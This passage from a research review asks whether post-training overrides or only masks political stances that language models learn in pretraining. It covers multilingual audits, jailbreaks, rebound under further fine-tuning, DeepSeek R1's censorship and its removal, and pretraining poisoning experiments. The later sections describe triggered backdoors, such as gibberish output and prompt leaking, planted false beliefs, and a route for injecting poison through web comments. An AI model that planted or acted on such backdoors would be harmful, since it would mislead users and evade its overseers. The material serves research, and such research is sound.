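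The content of the post-training also matters. Weeber and colleagues trained their models to agree or disagree with political statements and then tested them on nearly the same task, while the instructions in the Llama 2 experiment were not meant to change any political stance. A developer's English safety training might carry over to other languages on the subjects it covers and have little effect on other subjects in any language.

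An experiment could combine the two methods by adding the scripted news to Llama 2, applying English preference training that favours criticism of China's government, and then asking about that government in English and Chinese. If the answers became critical in English but stayed favourable in Chinese, English post-training would have left the pretrained stance in place. If they became critical in both languages, researchers would need one of the other tests to distinguish masking from override.

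### Audits in more languages

Other audits have found many differences between languages, but no consistent sign that the effect of post-training weakens outside English. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave the Political Compass test to seven chat models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the surrounding prompt. English answers were usually among the more left-wing and libertarian, while answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre or on the authoritarian right. One would expect a pattern like this if developers had taught the models a left-leaning style mainly in English.

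But a model that is weak in a language also tends to score near the centre, because more of its answers are random. Turkish and Slovenian were among the languages in which Llama 3.1 70B scored closest to the centre, and it officially supports neither. The larger Aya Expanse model gave far more unusable answers in Persian than in English, although it officially supports Persian. Weakness in a language can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Aya model scored firmly on the authoritarian right in Turkish and gave few unusable answers.

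The number of significant differences can be misleading too. Of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 languages, 28 differed significantly on the social axis in the smaller Aya model and 53 in the larger one, even though the larger model's scores were mostly closer together. Steadier answers make even a small difference statistically significant, so an audit should also report how large the differences are.

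*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found only a small average difference between German and English. The study used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice tool, which native German speakers translated into English. On a scale where 0% is the centre of the German parliament, the models averaged 13.5% left of centre in German and 15.0% in English. One model, Simplescaling S1, answered "neutral" to 21 statements in German and to none in English. The language can therefore affect how readily a model takes a side, as well as which side it takes.

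The most careful of these audits is by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave the Political Compass to five chat models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. All five leaned left economically in every language, but the size of the lean varied. These are the economic scores, on which lower means further left:

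| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored much further right in French than in English, which fits the idea that a left lean from English post-training fades in other languages. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large do not fit it, since both scored further left in French. The reversal between OpenAI's models also suggests that an old model's results are weak evidence about its successors.

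*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language changed the strength but not the direction of models' biases about politicians, countries and companies. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports large differences between languages on 62 political statements, but many of its average scores were too uncertain to distinguish from neutral. The 95% confidence intervals for its English average (−1.10) and Spanish average (−0.03) overlap widely. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) also found differences among five languages within one country, which that country's politics alone can't explain.

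### Which control separates which explanation

Suppose that a chat model favours a government more in one language than in another. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible reason | What one would expect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining text differs | The base model already shows the gap | Ask the base model in both languages, or change the pretraining text and keep the post-training the same |
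| Post-training was weaker in one language | The gap appears or widens during post-training | Repeat the same post-training in the other language |
| Translation changed the question | The gap depends on who translated it | Use independent translations and reworded questions within each language |
| The language suggests a different audience | Answers change with the reader whom the prompt describes | Keep the language fixed and vary the stated nationality of the person asking |

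Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment is strong evidence that pretraining text can cause a gap between languages. All their models got the same questions and fine-tuning, so translation and the implied audience can't explain why the scripted news had more effect than ordinary web pages. Their Chinese fine-tuning experiment was a version of the control for weaker post-training. Neither experiment can show how much each cause contributes to the gap in a commercial model.

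To test the effect of translation, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with machine translations of the English one. Of the 13 differences between languages that hadn't depended on a few particular questions, 12 remained. Rewording the statements within each language had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's economic score had been 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, and rewording eliminated this gap. Another political test also showed differences between languages, but in a different pattern. A study that uses one questionnaire and one translation is therefore poor evidence about which way a language shifts a model.

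The effect of the perceived audience is harder to rule out. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that chat models can adapt to the person they seem to be talking to, and a question in Chinese suggests a Chinese reader. A model might give that reader a warmer answer about China even if Chinese text had not made it favour the government in general. Researchers could test this by asking in English on behalf of somebody in Beijing, and in Chinese on behalf of somebody in Toronto. The audience would be the better explanation if the answers changed with the stated location, while the pretraining text or the post-training would be the better explanation if they changed with the language.

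A related experiment suggests that nationality may matter less than language. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and also assigned them nationalities. Changing the language spread a model's scores about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality. But the experiment assigned nationalities to the model rather than the user, and it used machine translation, so both who the model thinks is asking and the translation itself could explain some of the gap.

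### Role prompts that name no side

When a chat model is asked to play a conservative and gives conservative answers, this shows only that it can follow the instruction. A failure to give such answers would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to refuse the role or may play it badly.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked their models to answer as supporters of five Argentine political currents, including Peronists and libertarians, in all three languages. The roles changed the differences between languages in irregular ways. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear differences without a role but did under four of the five roles. Mistral Large showed clear differences only without a role. One possible reason is that a word like "libertario" has different associations in Spanish and in English. These results are a reason not to combine a language test with a partisan role, but they are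 not evidence that a hidden stance came back.

The role-play scenarios in *PoliticsBench* come closer to what the test needs, because the situation creates the pressure to take a side. But a role-play test, like the internal tests, has to start with a stance that the base model held and the chat model no longer expresses in ordinary answers, and none of the persona studies described here started with one.

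A better test would use roles that don't imply a party, such as a novelist's narrator who has to choose between two policies, or a committee member who must cast a deciding vote. No role is perfectly neutral, because writers associate occupations, ages and places with political views. The researchers would therefore use many roles and put the base model through the same ones. For each issue they could then calculate how far the chat model had gone back towards its pretrained stance:

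return = (chat stance in role − ordinary chat stance) / (base stance in role − ordinary chat stance)

A value of 0 means no return to the base model's stance, and 1 means a complete return. Suppose that scores run from −1 (right) to 1 (left), and that the chat model is ordinarily neutral on two issues. On rent control, the base model scores 0.6 and the chat model in role scores 0.3, so the return is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. On nuclear power, the base model scores −0.5 and the chat model in role scores 0.2, so the return is 0.2 / −0.5 = −0.4. The chat model moved left on both issues, even though the base model leaned right on nuclear power. The role would then have brought out a general left lean, probably from post-training, rather than the pretrained stances. Positive values both on issues where the base model leans left and on issues where it leans right would be evidence that the pretrained stances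 had survived.

The measure works only where the base model has a clear stance, because dividing by a difference close to zero would make the result meaningless. Repeating the test with the roles reworded would also be wise, for the same reason that Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded their questionnaires.

### What a jailbreak can add

Jailbreaks show that safety training can stop a model from giving certain answers while leaving it able to give them, so a refusal does not prove that the model has lost the underlying knowledge or skill. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found weaker safety alignment in languages with fewer resources. In those languages, a model may be more likely to give an answer that its safety training was supposed to prevent.

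A political stance drawn out by a jailbreak is harder to interpret than a forbidden answer. If a chat model normally declines to choose between two parties and a jailbreak gets it to pick one, the choice might reflect its pretrained stance, a lean that post-training added, or a side the jailbreak suggested. A prompt that encourages a model to ignore its rules may also make it imitate someone who enjoys breaking rules, and the training text may associate such people with particular politics.

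Direct evidence that jailbreaks or role prompts bring back a pretrained political stance is therefore very scarce, and none of the work described here has shown it happening. An experimenter could test for it with pairs of models like those in the Llama 2 experiment, which differ only in the text added during pretraining. Both models would first need enough post-training to make their ordinary answers alike. The experimenter would then give both the same prompt, one that names no side. If each model favoured the position in its own added text, the stance could not have come from the prompt. If both took the same side, the prompt or their shared training would be the more likely source.

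## Training the model further and watching where it moves

Researchers can also train a finished chat model further and watch which way its stances move. What this reveals depends on the training data. If the data are unrelated to politics, such as cookery questions, and an old stance comes back, post-training had only suppressed it. Training towards a chosen side is less informative, because the data mostly determine which way the stances move, and only the speed of the change is evidence about what the model learned earlier. Training towards even-handedness shows whether a developer can remove a slant from the answers, but not whether the slant would return.

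### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect old behaviour to return. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance (a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour) and rebound (a post-trained model quickly moves back towards that behaviour when it is trained against the post-training).

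Their argument relies on treating a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with 12.5% takes 3. A model that predicts a corpus well therefore compresses it well. If a model of limited size has to compress several datasets together, it saves the most space by fitting the largest one closely.

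Suppose that D₁ is the large pretraining dataset and D₂ the much smaller post-training dataset, and that somebody adds a little new data. The model then fits both old datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of loss on D₁

Olmo 3 has roughly 4 terabytes of pretraining text and 3 gigabytes of SFT data, so the ratio would be about 1,300. A little further training should then damage the assistant's habits far more than the pretrained ones. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

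The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the model learned from all the datasets at once, each in proportion to its size. In practice, post-training comes last and has far more influence than the size of its datasets suggests. SFT data are less than 0.1% of the text in the Olmo example, yet Bhatia and colleagues showed that a short run of SFT can change a model's stances. Most of the pretraining text also has little to do with answering a user's political question, so its total size is probably the wrong measure of its influence. The derivation gives a reason to expect some rebound, but it does not reliably predict how much.

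### What the elasticity experiments measured

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on general instructions, questions about truthfulness, or safety dialogues. They saved a version of each model after each third of the training data and collected its answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (inverse).

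The inverse direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. When Llama 2 7B had learned from the general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the third version back to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model is easier to move in that direction, because

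training loss = unpredictability of the target text + mismatch between the model and that text

If the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier state. Subtracting the first term would remove this problem. Every saved version had also already undergone some fine-tuning, so the experiment compares stages of fine-tuning and doesn't measure a return to the base model.

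The rebound experiment used two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and replying safely to users. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models given the most examples in the first round scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest after a small amount of second-round training and ended up below the others. The scores then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

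The levelling-off fits a return to pretrained behaviour. But if the models were simply returning to the same starting point, they should end up close together, and this wouldn't explain why the most positive ones ended up lowest. The negative examples also taught the negative tone directly, which accounts for part of the fall.

Ji and colleagues didn't measure political stances in any of these experiments. The film reviews are the nearest equivalent, because the pretraining text contains plenty of writing on both sides.

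### A rebound that runs both ways

A later theory doesn't need a special pull towards pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the chance of a desired kind of answer changes during SFT. One part of the change comes from the training data. The other, which they call the rebound force, comes from the model's own current answers. In the simplest case it is

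−a × C₁ + (1 − a) × C₂

Here *a* is the probability of the desired kind of answer, such as a balanced one. C₁ measures how concentrated the model's next-token choices are when it goes on to give a balanced answer, and C₂ measures the same thing for one-sided answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it is 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.05 if it picks evenly among 20.

Suppose that a model gives balanced answers 95% of the time and always opens them with one of two equally likely words, while its one-sided answers open with any of 20. The force at the first word is

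−0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.05 = −0.47

If the balanced answers also had 20 possible openings, it would be only −0.045. So a model that learned balance from a stock phrase should lose that balance more easily than one that learned it from varied examples. This could matter for a chat model like Tam's, if its neutrality depends on stock openings.

The formula has no term for the pretraining corpus. A model that gave one-sided answers 95% of the time, in equally narrow wording, would face a force of +0.47 back towards balance. Huang and colleagues didn't test politics either, but they report reversals of this kind for safety training, for sentiment, and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

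A quick reversal is weak evidence of a hidden pretrained stance, because it may only undo the narrow training that came before. The evidence that post-training only hid the base model's stances is much stronger if the model returns to them issue by issue, moving left on some and right on others.

In the same experiments, a model relearned a behaviour faster than it had first learned it, even when later training had weakened the behaviour in its answers. So earlier training can leave a trace that doesn't show in the answers but that the speed of relearning can reveal. But both pretraining and post-training leave such traces.

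### Training on unrelated material

Harmless training can weaken safety behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Dolly. They compared 3,000 random examples with 3,000 that had large gradients, meaning that each would change the model's weights a lot, and 3,000 with middling gradients. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

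| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Large gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with large gradients also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as we would expect from the elasticity argument. But Llama's return was far from complete. Even after the most damaging training, it was still closer to the original chat model (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51), where 0 means identical predictions.

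The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, which clash with a chat model's habit of writing at length. If the test were repeated with politics, training on short answers might wear away the model's balanced style and make it pick a side, and that side could reflect a lean from either stage of training. A political version should therefore use long answers on neutral subjects and check whether the model moves towards its base version's stance on each issue. It may not, since the benign-tampering result in *Alignment Pretraining*, covered in the next section, is evidence against such a rebound.

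### Training towards a chosen side

A small amount of fine-tuning data can give a chat model a new political slant. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 34,434 left-leaning passages (7.6 million tokens) to make LeftWingGPT, and on 31,848 right-leaning passages (6.8 million tokens) to make RightWingGPT. The passages came from magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *National Review*, from books by writers on each side, and from answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. The two models moved in opposite directions on the political tests, and Rozado describes the effect as symmetric.

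As with steering, equal movement to either side doesn't reveal a hidden stance. Rozado also started from a chat model, so his experiment can't separate what GPT-3.5 learned in pretraining from what it learned afterwards. He reports where the models ended up but not how quickly they got there, so one side could still have been easier to teach.

How quickly a model shifts also needs careful interpretation, because a model can pick up a new habit from very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82% when the training answers varied and 98.5% when they were all the same stock refusal. Some of what looks like a disposition to relearn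 may therefore come from uniform training examples.

A fair test would start with an issue on which the base model reliably took a side and the chat model is neutral. The researchers would train one copy of the chat model towards the old stance and another towards the opposite stance. They would train a third copy to take a side that the model never had, for example in a made-up dispute between two town councils. The examples should match in length, style and variety. The invented numbers below are the training examples each copy needs before 80% of its answers take the side it is learning:

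| What the model retains | Old stance | Opposite stance | Stance it never had |
|---|---|---|---|
| A masked stance | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Knowledge of both sides, but no stance | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| No usable trace of either | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Without the made-up dispute, we couldn't tell whether a model that learns both sides of the real issue equally fast is familiar with both or with neither. The neutral starting point matters because a model learns more easily in the direction it already leans, as Bhatia and colleagues found with DPO.

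The researchers would need several runs, covering some issues on which the base model leaned left and some on which it leaned right, as in the internal and role-play tests. They should also check the post-training data for examples of the old stance, since those alone could speed up relearning.

Even a clear result would be weaker evidence of masking if the stance returns only when the model is trained on it again than if it returns after unrelated training. The stance has left a trace in the model, but that trace may have no effect on the model's answers until the retraining.

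### DeepSeek's restriction and its removal

The Chinese company DeepSeek built two models, V3 and R1, on the same pretrained base. R1, a reasoning model, normally writes out its working before it answers, but on many questions about Chinese politics it skips the working and either refuses or gives a stock reply praising China's government. Naseh and colleagues call both kinds of response censorship.

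To study it, they gathered questions on sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that three models from other companies treated as unsafe and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. They then gave the same questions to other models:

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% |
| V3 | 13.4% |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned by DeepSeek on R1's outputs | 0.15% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

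R1's censorship rate was 100% because the researchers selected the questions by its responses. In a separate test without this selection, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% on 86. The lowest rate they report was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. Together, these figures imply an overall rate of at least 94%, so the selection exaggerates R1's censorship only slightly.

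V3 and R1 share their pretraining, so the large difference between them must come mostly from what DeepSeek did afterwards. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions when they were asked in Chinese, but 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, which would fit post-training that concentrated on Chinese and English. V3's 13.4% censorship rate could come from its own post-training or from state-controlled news in the pretraining text, and only the shared base model's answers could separate the two.

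The American company Perplexity then retrained R1 to remove the restriction. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the resulting model, reports that human and automated judges checked it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censorship. In an independent test by Naseh and colleagues, R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions. The questions were probably new to the model, though many of the topics would not have been.

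This shows that R1 can discuss the subjects without the restriction. It also fits Lin's argument against the filter picture, since Perplexity changed the behaviour by retraining the weights. But it doesn't show which views on China R1 had learned in pretraining. Perplexity supplied new answers as well as questions, and The Decoder notes that the company didn't disclose exactly where they came from. When R1 1776 criticizes the Chinese government, it may be repeating what Perplexity taught it. Its answers on topics far from the 300 would be more informative, especially if researchers compared them with the base model's answers.

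Some evidence suggests that retraining left the restriction partly in place. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested the smaller 70B version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model mostly answered questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but it refused them again when its weights were rounded to 8-bit numbers to save memory. Rounding adds no political information, so the tendency to refuse must have survived in the weights. Rounding the original Llama model's weights in the same way would test whether rounding alone produces some of these refusals.

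The 70B model descends from Meta's Llama, so the refusals that came back probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. Perplexity's retraining seems to have masked behavior from this earlier round of post-training. A developer who tested only the full-precision model would have missed the refusals.

The two research groups disagree about how censored Perplexity's starting model was. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 70B model refused many subjects sensitive to the Party, while Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in what appears to be the same model. Their methods differed, which may explain the conflict. Rager and colleagues had the model write its own requests about each subject and counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time, whereas Naseh and colleagues used fixed questions. A censorship rate near zero on one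 set of prompts therefore doesn't prove that a restriction is absent.

### Training towards even-handedness

Developers usually want to remove a slant rather than replace it with another. Rozado tried this early on with a third version of GPT-3.5, DepolarizingGPT. He trained it on 14,293 passages meant to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and it scored closer to the centre on his tests. He attributes this to moderate answers rather than to left-wing and right-wing answers cancelling out.

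A model can score near the center on a political test and still treat the two sides unequally. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by giving a model the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a general attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. Each reply might seem reasonable by itself, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

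A judge model gives each pair of replies two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures differences in framing between the replies, such as extra caveats on one side. Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully each reply does what the user asked. A model that hedges everything does well on Sentiment Consistency and badly on Helpfulness Consistency, while a model that argues whatever the user wants does the reverse.

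Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses reinforcement learning to raise both. On some prompts the reward is for a helpful reply. On the others it is

reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

so an empty or evasive reply earns little or nothing, however balanced it is. The judge decides what counts as balanced by placing the reply between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and used GPT-5.5 to score the results:

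| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before PCT | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Helpfulness Consistency averages scores from separate replies, so despite its name it doesn't directly measure equal treatment. A model that scored 100% on left-wing requests and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, and so would a model that scored 75% on both. This is less of a problem for the result after PCT, because an average of 95.1% over equal numbers of requests allows a gap of at most about 10 points. The Sentiment score doesn't have this weakness, and at 61.5% the judge still found a good deal of asymmetry.

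### Do the gains hold outside the training prompts?

PCT's gains carried over to other tests. On Anthropic's public even-handedness benchmark, which pairs requests from opposing sides and uses quite different prompt templates, Qwen3-14B rose from 82% to 98%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test further from the training task, the researchers had the model choose between outcomes for different groups of people and inferred how much weight it gave to each group's lives. The distance from equal weights fell in all four categories, by between 24% and 67%.

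The result for policy preferences is less clear. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between American policy proposals and placed it on a scale with American politicians. They write that PCT made the preferences more centrist, but also that the model stayed within the same range as before. PCT is meant to reduce slanted presentation rather than change which policies a model favours, so a small change here would not be a failure. But it would mean that a model can learn to write fairly about both sides while still favouring many of the same policies when it has to choose, and that someone who saw only its essays might conclude that the slant had gone.

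Balanced training also depends on the examples that define balance. If the right-leaning examples are more extreme than the left-leaning ones, the midpoint will be too far to the right, and the model will learn to treat that midpoint as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked their machine-written examples for this but have not tried examples written by people. Their topics are mostly American or Western, and all their prompts are single requests, so the results may not extend to other countries' politics or to long conversations.

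OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own measurements of political bias. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluation scores single replies for five kinds of bias but doesn't compare how helpful a model is to opposing sides, as Anthropic's benchmark does. As with other scores, researchers who test only the finished model can't use these to tell whether post-training overrode its slant or only masked it.

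Anthropic also publishes instructions on even-handedness that it gives to Claude at the start of a conversation. When Phan and colleagues tried these instructions on Claude models, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much. The instructions seem to have made the models more balanced by making them more cautious. They don't change the weights, so any slant there remains when a user runs the model without the instructions.

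PCT trains the model with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. Removing the correction would restore the old model exactly, but this doesn't settle whether the slant would return while the correction stays in use. Phan and colleagues' main experiments don't include further training after PCT, so the obvious next step would be to fine-tune the corrected model on long answers about neutral subjects and repeat all the tests. If the essays became slanted again in the directions that Qwen3-14B favoured before PCT, that would mean PCT had masked the slant.

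## Planting a stance in pretraining and then applying post-training

In the tests so far, researchers had to infer what a model had learned in pretraining, often from a base model's erratic answers. They can avoid this by adding a stance to the pretraining text themselves. They train one model with the added text and one without it, give both the same post-training, and compare the two before and after. This is the strongest design for the question because the researchers know what they added and can measure how much of it remains. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media had most of these features, but its post-training was no stronger than general fine-tuning.

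Poisoning means adding text to a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. Poisoning experiments suggest that post-training usually weakens a planted stance but does not always remove it. One team then trained its models further on harmless material and did not see the pretrained behaviour return.

### Measuring how much survives

The comparison needs four scores, from the base and chat versions of both models. The share of the planted effect that survives is

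share kept = (planted chat − clean chat) / (planted base − clean base)

Suppose a planted base model favours a certain company in 80% of its answers and a clean base model does so in 50%. After post-training, the figures are 60% and 45%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 15, so half of the effect remains. Without the clean chat model, a researcher would have to compare 60% with the clean base model's 50% and would conclude that only a third of the effect remained. Including the clean chat model corrects for changes that post-training makes to every model.

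A share near 0 fits both override and masking. A share well above 0 means that post-training has not fully done either.

### Sleeper Agents planted its behaviour later

In the best-known experiment on planted behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour after pretraining rather than in the pretraining text. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the experiment fine-tuned pretrained models on a large amount of malicious data. This gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Safety training on clean data then failed to remove it.

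That result shows that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but it is weak evidence about pretraining. The models learned the backdoor from a concentrated set of examples shortly before safety training began, whereas in a pretraining corpus the same examples would be scattered among billions of words on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

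The researchers built models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, and trained each on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned dialogues made up 0.1% of the tokens and appeared at random points in training. For post-training, they used SFT on a public collection of helpful conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, and then DPO on the same datasets. The poisoned dialogues imitated the chat formats of other companies' models, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to a format used only in post-training.

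Three of the four planted behaviours depended on a trigger. The first was to reply with gibberish. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models did this for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and without the trigger they were indistinguishable from clean models. The effect persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. The second was to repeat the prompt word for word, which could expose confidential instructions. This also persisted, and all but the smallest poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models.

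The third behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably persist, since the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. The post-training data opposed this behaviour more directly than the other three, so the result may mean that safety training can override a planted behaviour when it targets that behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training to write a coherent harmful answer. Post-training also didn't remove every trace of the poison, because the trigger still changed the replies drastically, often turning them into nonsense. The result conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*, and the researchers leave the question open.

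### A planted preference with no trigger

The fourth behaviour, which the researchers call belief manipulation, comes closest to a political slant. It has no trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about the subject. The researchers planted a preference for one product in each of 50 pairs, such as HP and Epson printers, and a false answer to each of 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each pair or factual comparison, they wrote 50 questions, put 40 into the training text and kept ten for testing. They chose the favoured product at random, so any preferences the models already had should roughly cancel out.

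The test compares the probabilities of two replies, one for each side. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7B model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each state.

Post-training therefore doesn't automatically remove a preference learned in pretraining, though this experiment can't show how much it removes. Zhang and colleagues count an effect as persistent if any measurable difference from the clean model remains at the end. They report only example outputs for the base models, so the denominator of the formula above can't be calculated. They also count a planted reply as preferred even if it is only slightly more probable than the other.

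A planted preference between printers differs from a political slant in other ways. The test questions were new wordings of comparisons the model had already seen, so they don't show whether the preference spread to related subjects, as a slant does across issues. The dialogues were also repetitive, whereas a real corpus expresses a political stance in many different ways. The 100 million tokens of poison contained only about 4,000 different dialogues, so if each was around 50 tokens long, the model saw each one about 500 times. And the post-training data probably contained little about printers or the size of Texas, so it probably didn't contradict what the researchers had planted.

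### Web comments as a source of planted text

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the planted effect before and after SFT. They also asked whether an outsider could get such text into a corpus through public comments on web pages. To test this without posting anything on real websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages and ran the pages through the Olmo team's filters.

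About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The inserted text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus. The estimate is probably on the high side, because it treats every page with comments as open to an attacker, and fewer than a quarter of them accepted comments without an account. It also counts documents, and a short comment is only a small part of a page, so the share of tokens would be much lower.

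Political actors may already be trying to plant a stance in pretraining data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, found material from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. This doesn't show that the material got through any developer's filters or changed a model.

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on data that planted a preference for one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then applied SFT on general chat and safety data with no planted content. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table shows how much more often they preferred the planted company than clean models of the same size did. The last column applies the formula.

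| Model size (weights) | Effect in the base model | Effect after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

SFT removed most of the preference, even though the fine-tuning presumably had nothing to do with these companies. The share of the preference that remained fell as the models grew, though not steadily. The published scores have no margins of error and are based on 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so an effect of one to three points may be noise.

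Repetition is unlikely to be the main reason, even though the larger models trained on more tokens and so went through the same 40 examples many more times. When only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model went through each example fewer times than the smallest model did at 0.1%, and it still kept only about a fifth of the effect.

A more serious problem is that the prompt format changed between the two measurements. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its planted text and each chat model in the chat format, so some of the loss may come from the format change rather than from SFT. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the effect in the largest model fell from 18.2 points before SFT to −0.3 after it. Testing the chat model in the planted text's format would help settle this. If the preference came back, SFT would only have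 masked it in ordinary chats.

### Planting good and bad examples of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) planted something broader than a preference between two companies. They tested whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant if its pretraining text describes AI systems behaving badly. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, the last stage of pretraining. About 1% of the text was machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. In one version of the documents, the AI acts as its developers would want (aligned), and in the other it does not (misaligned).

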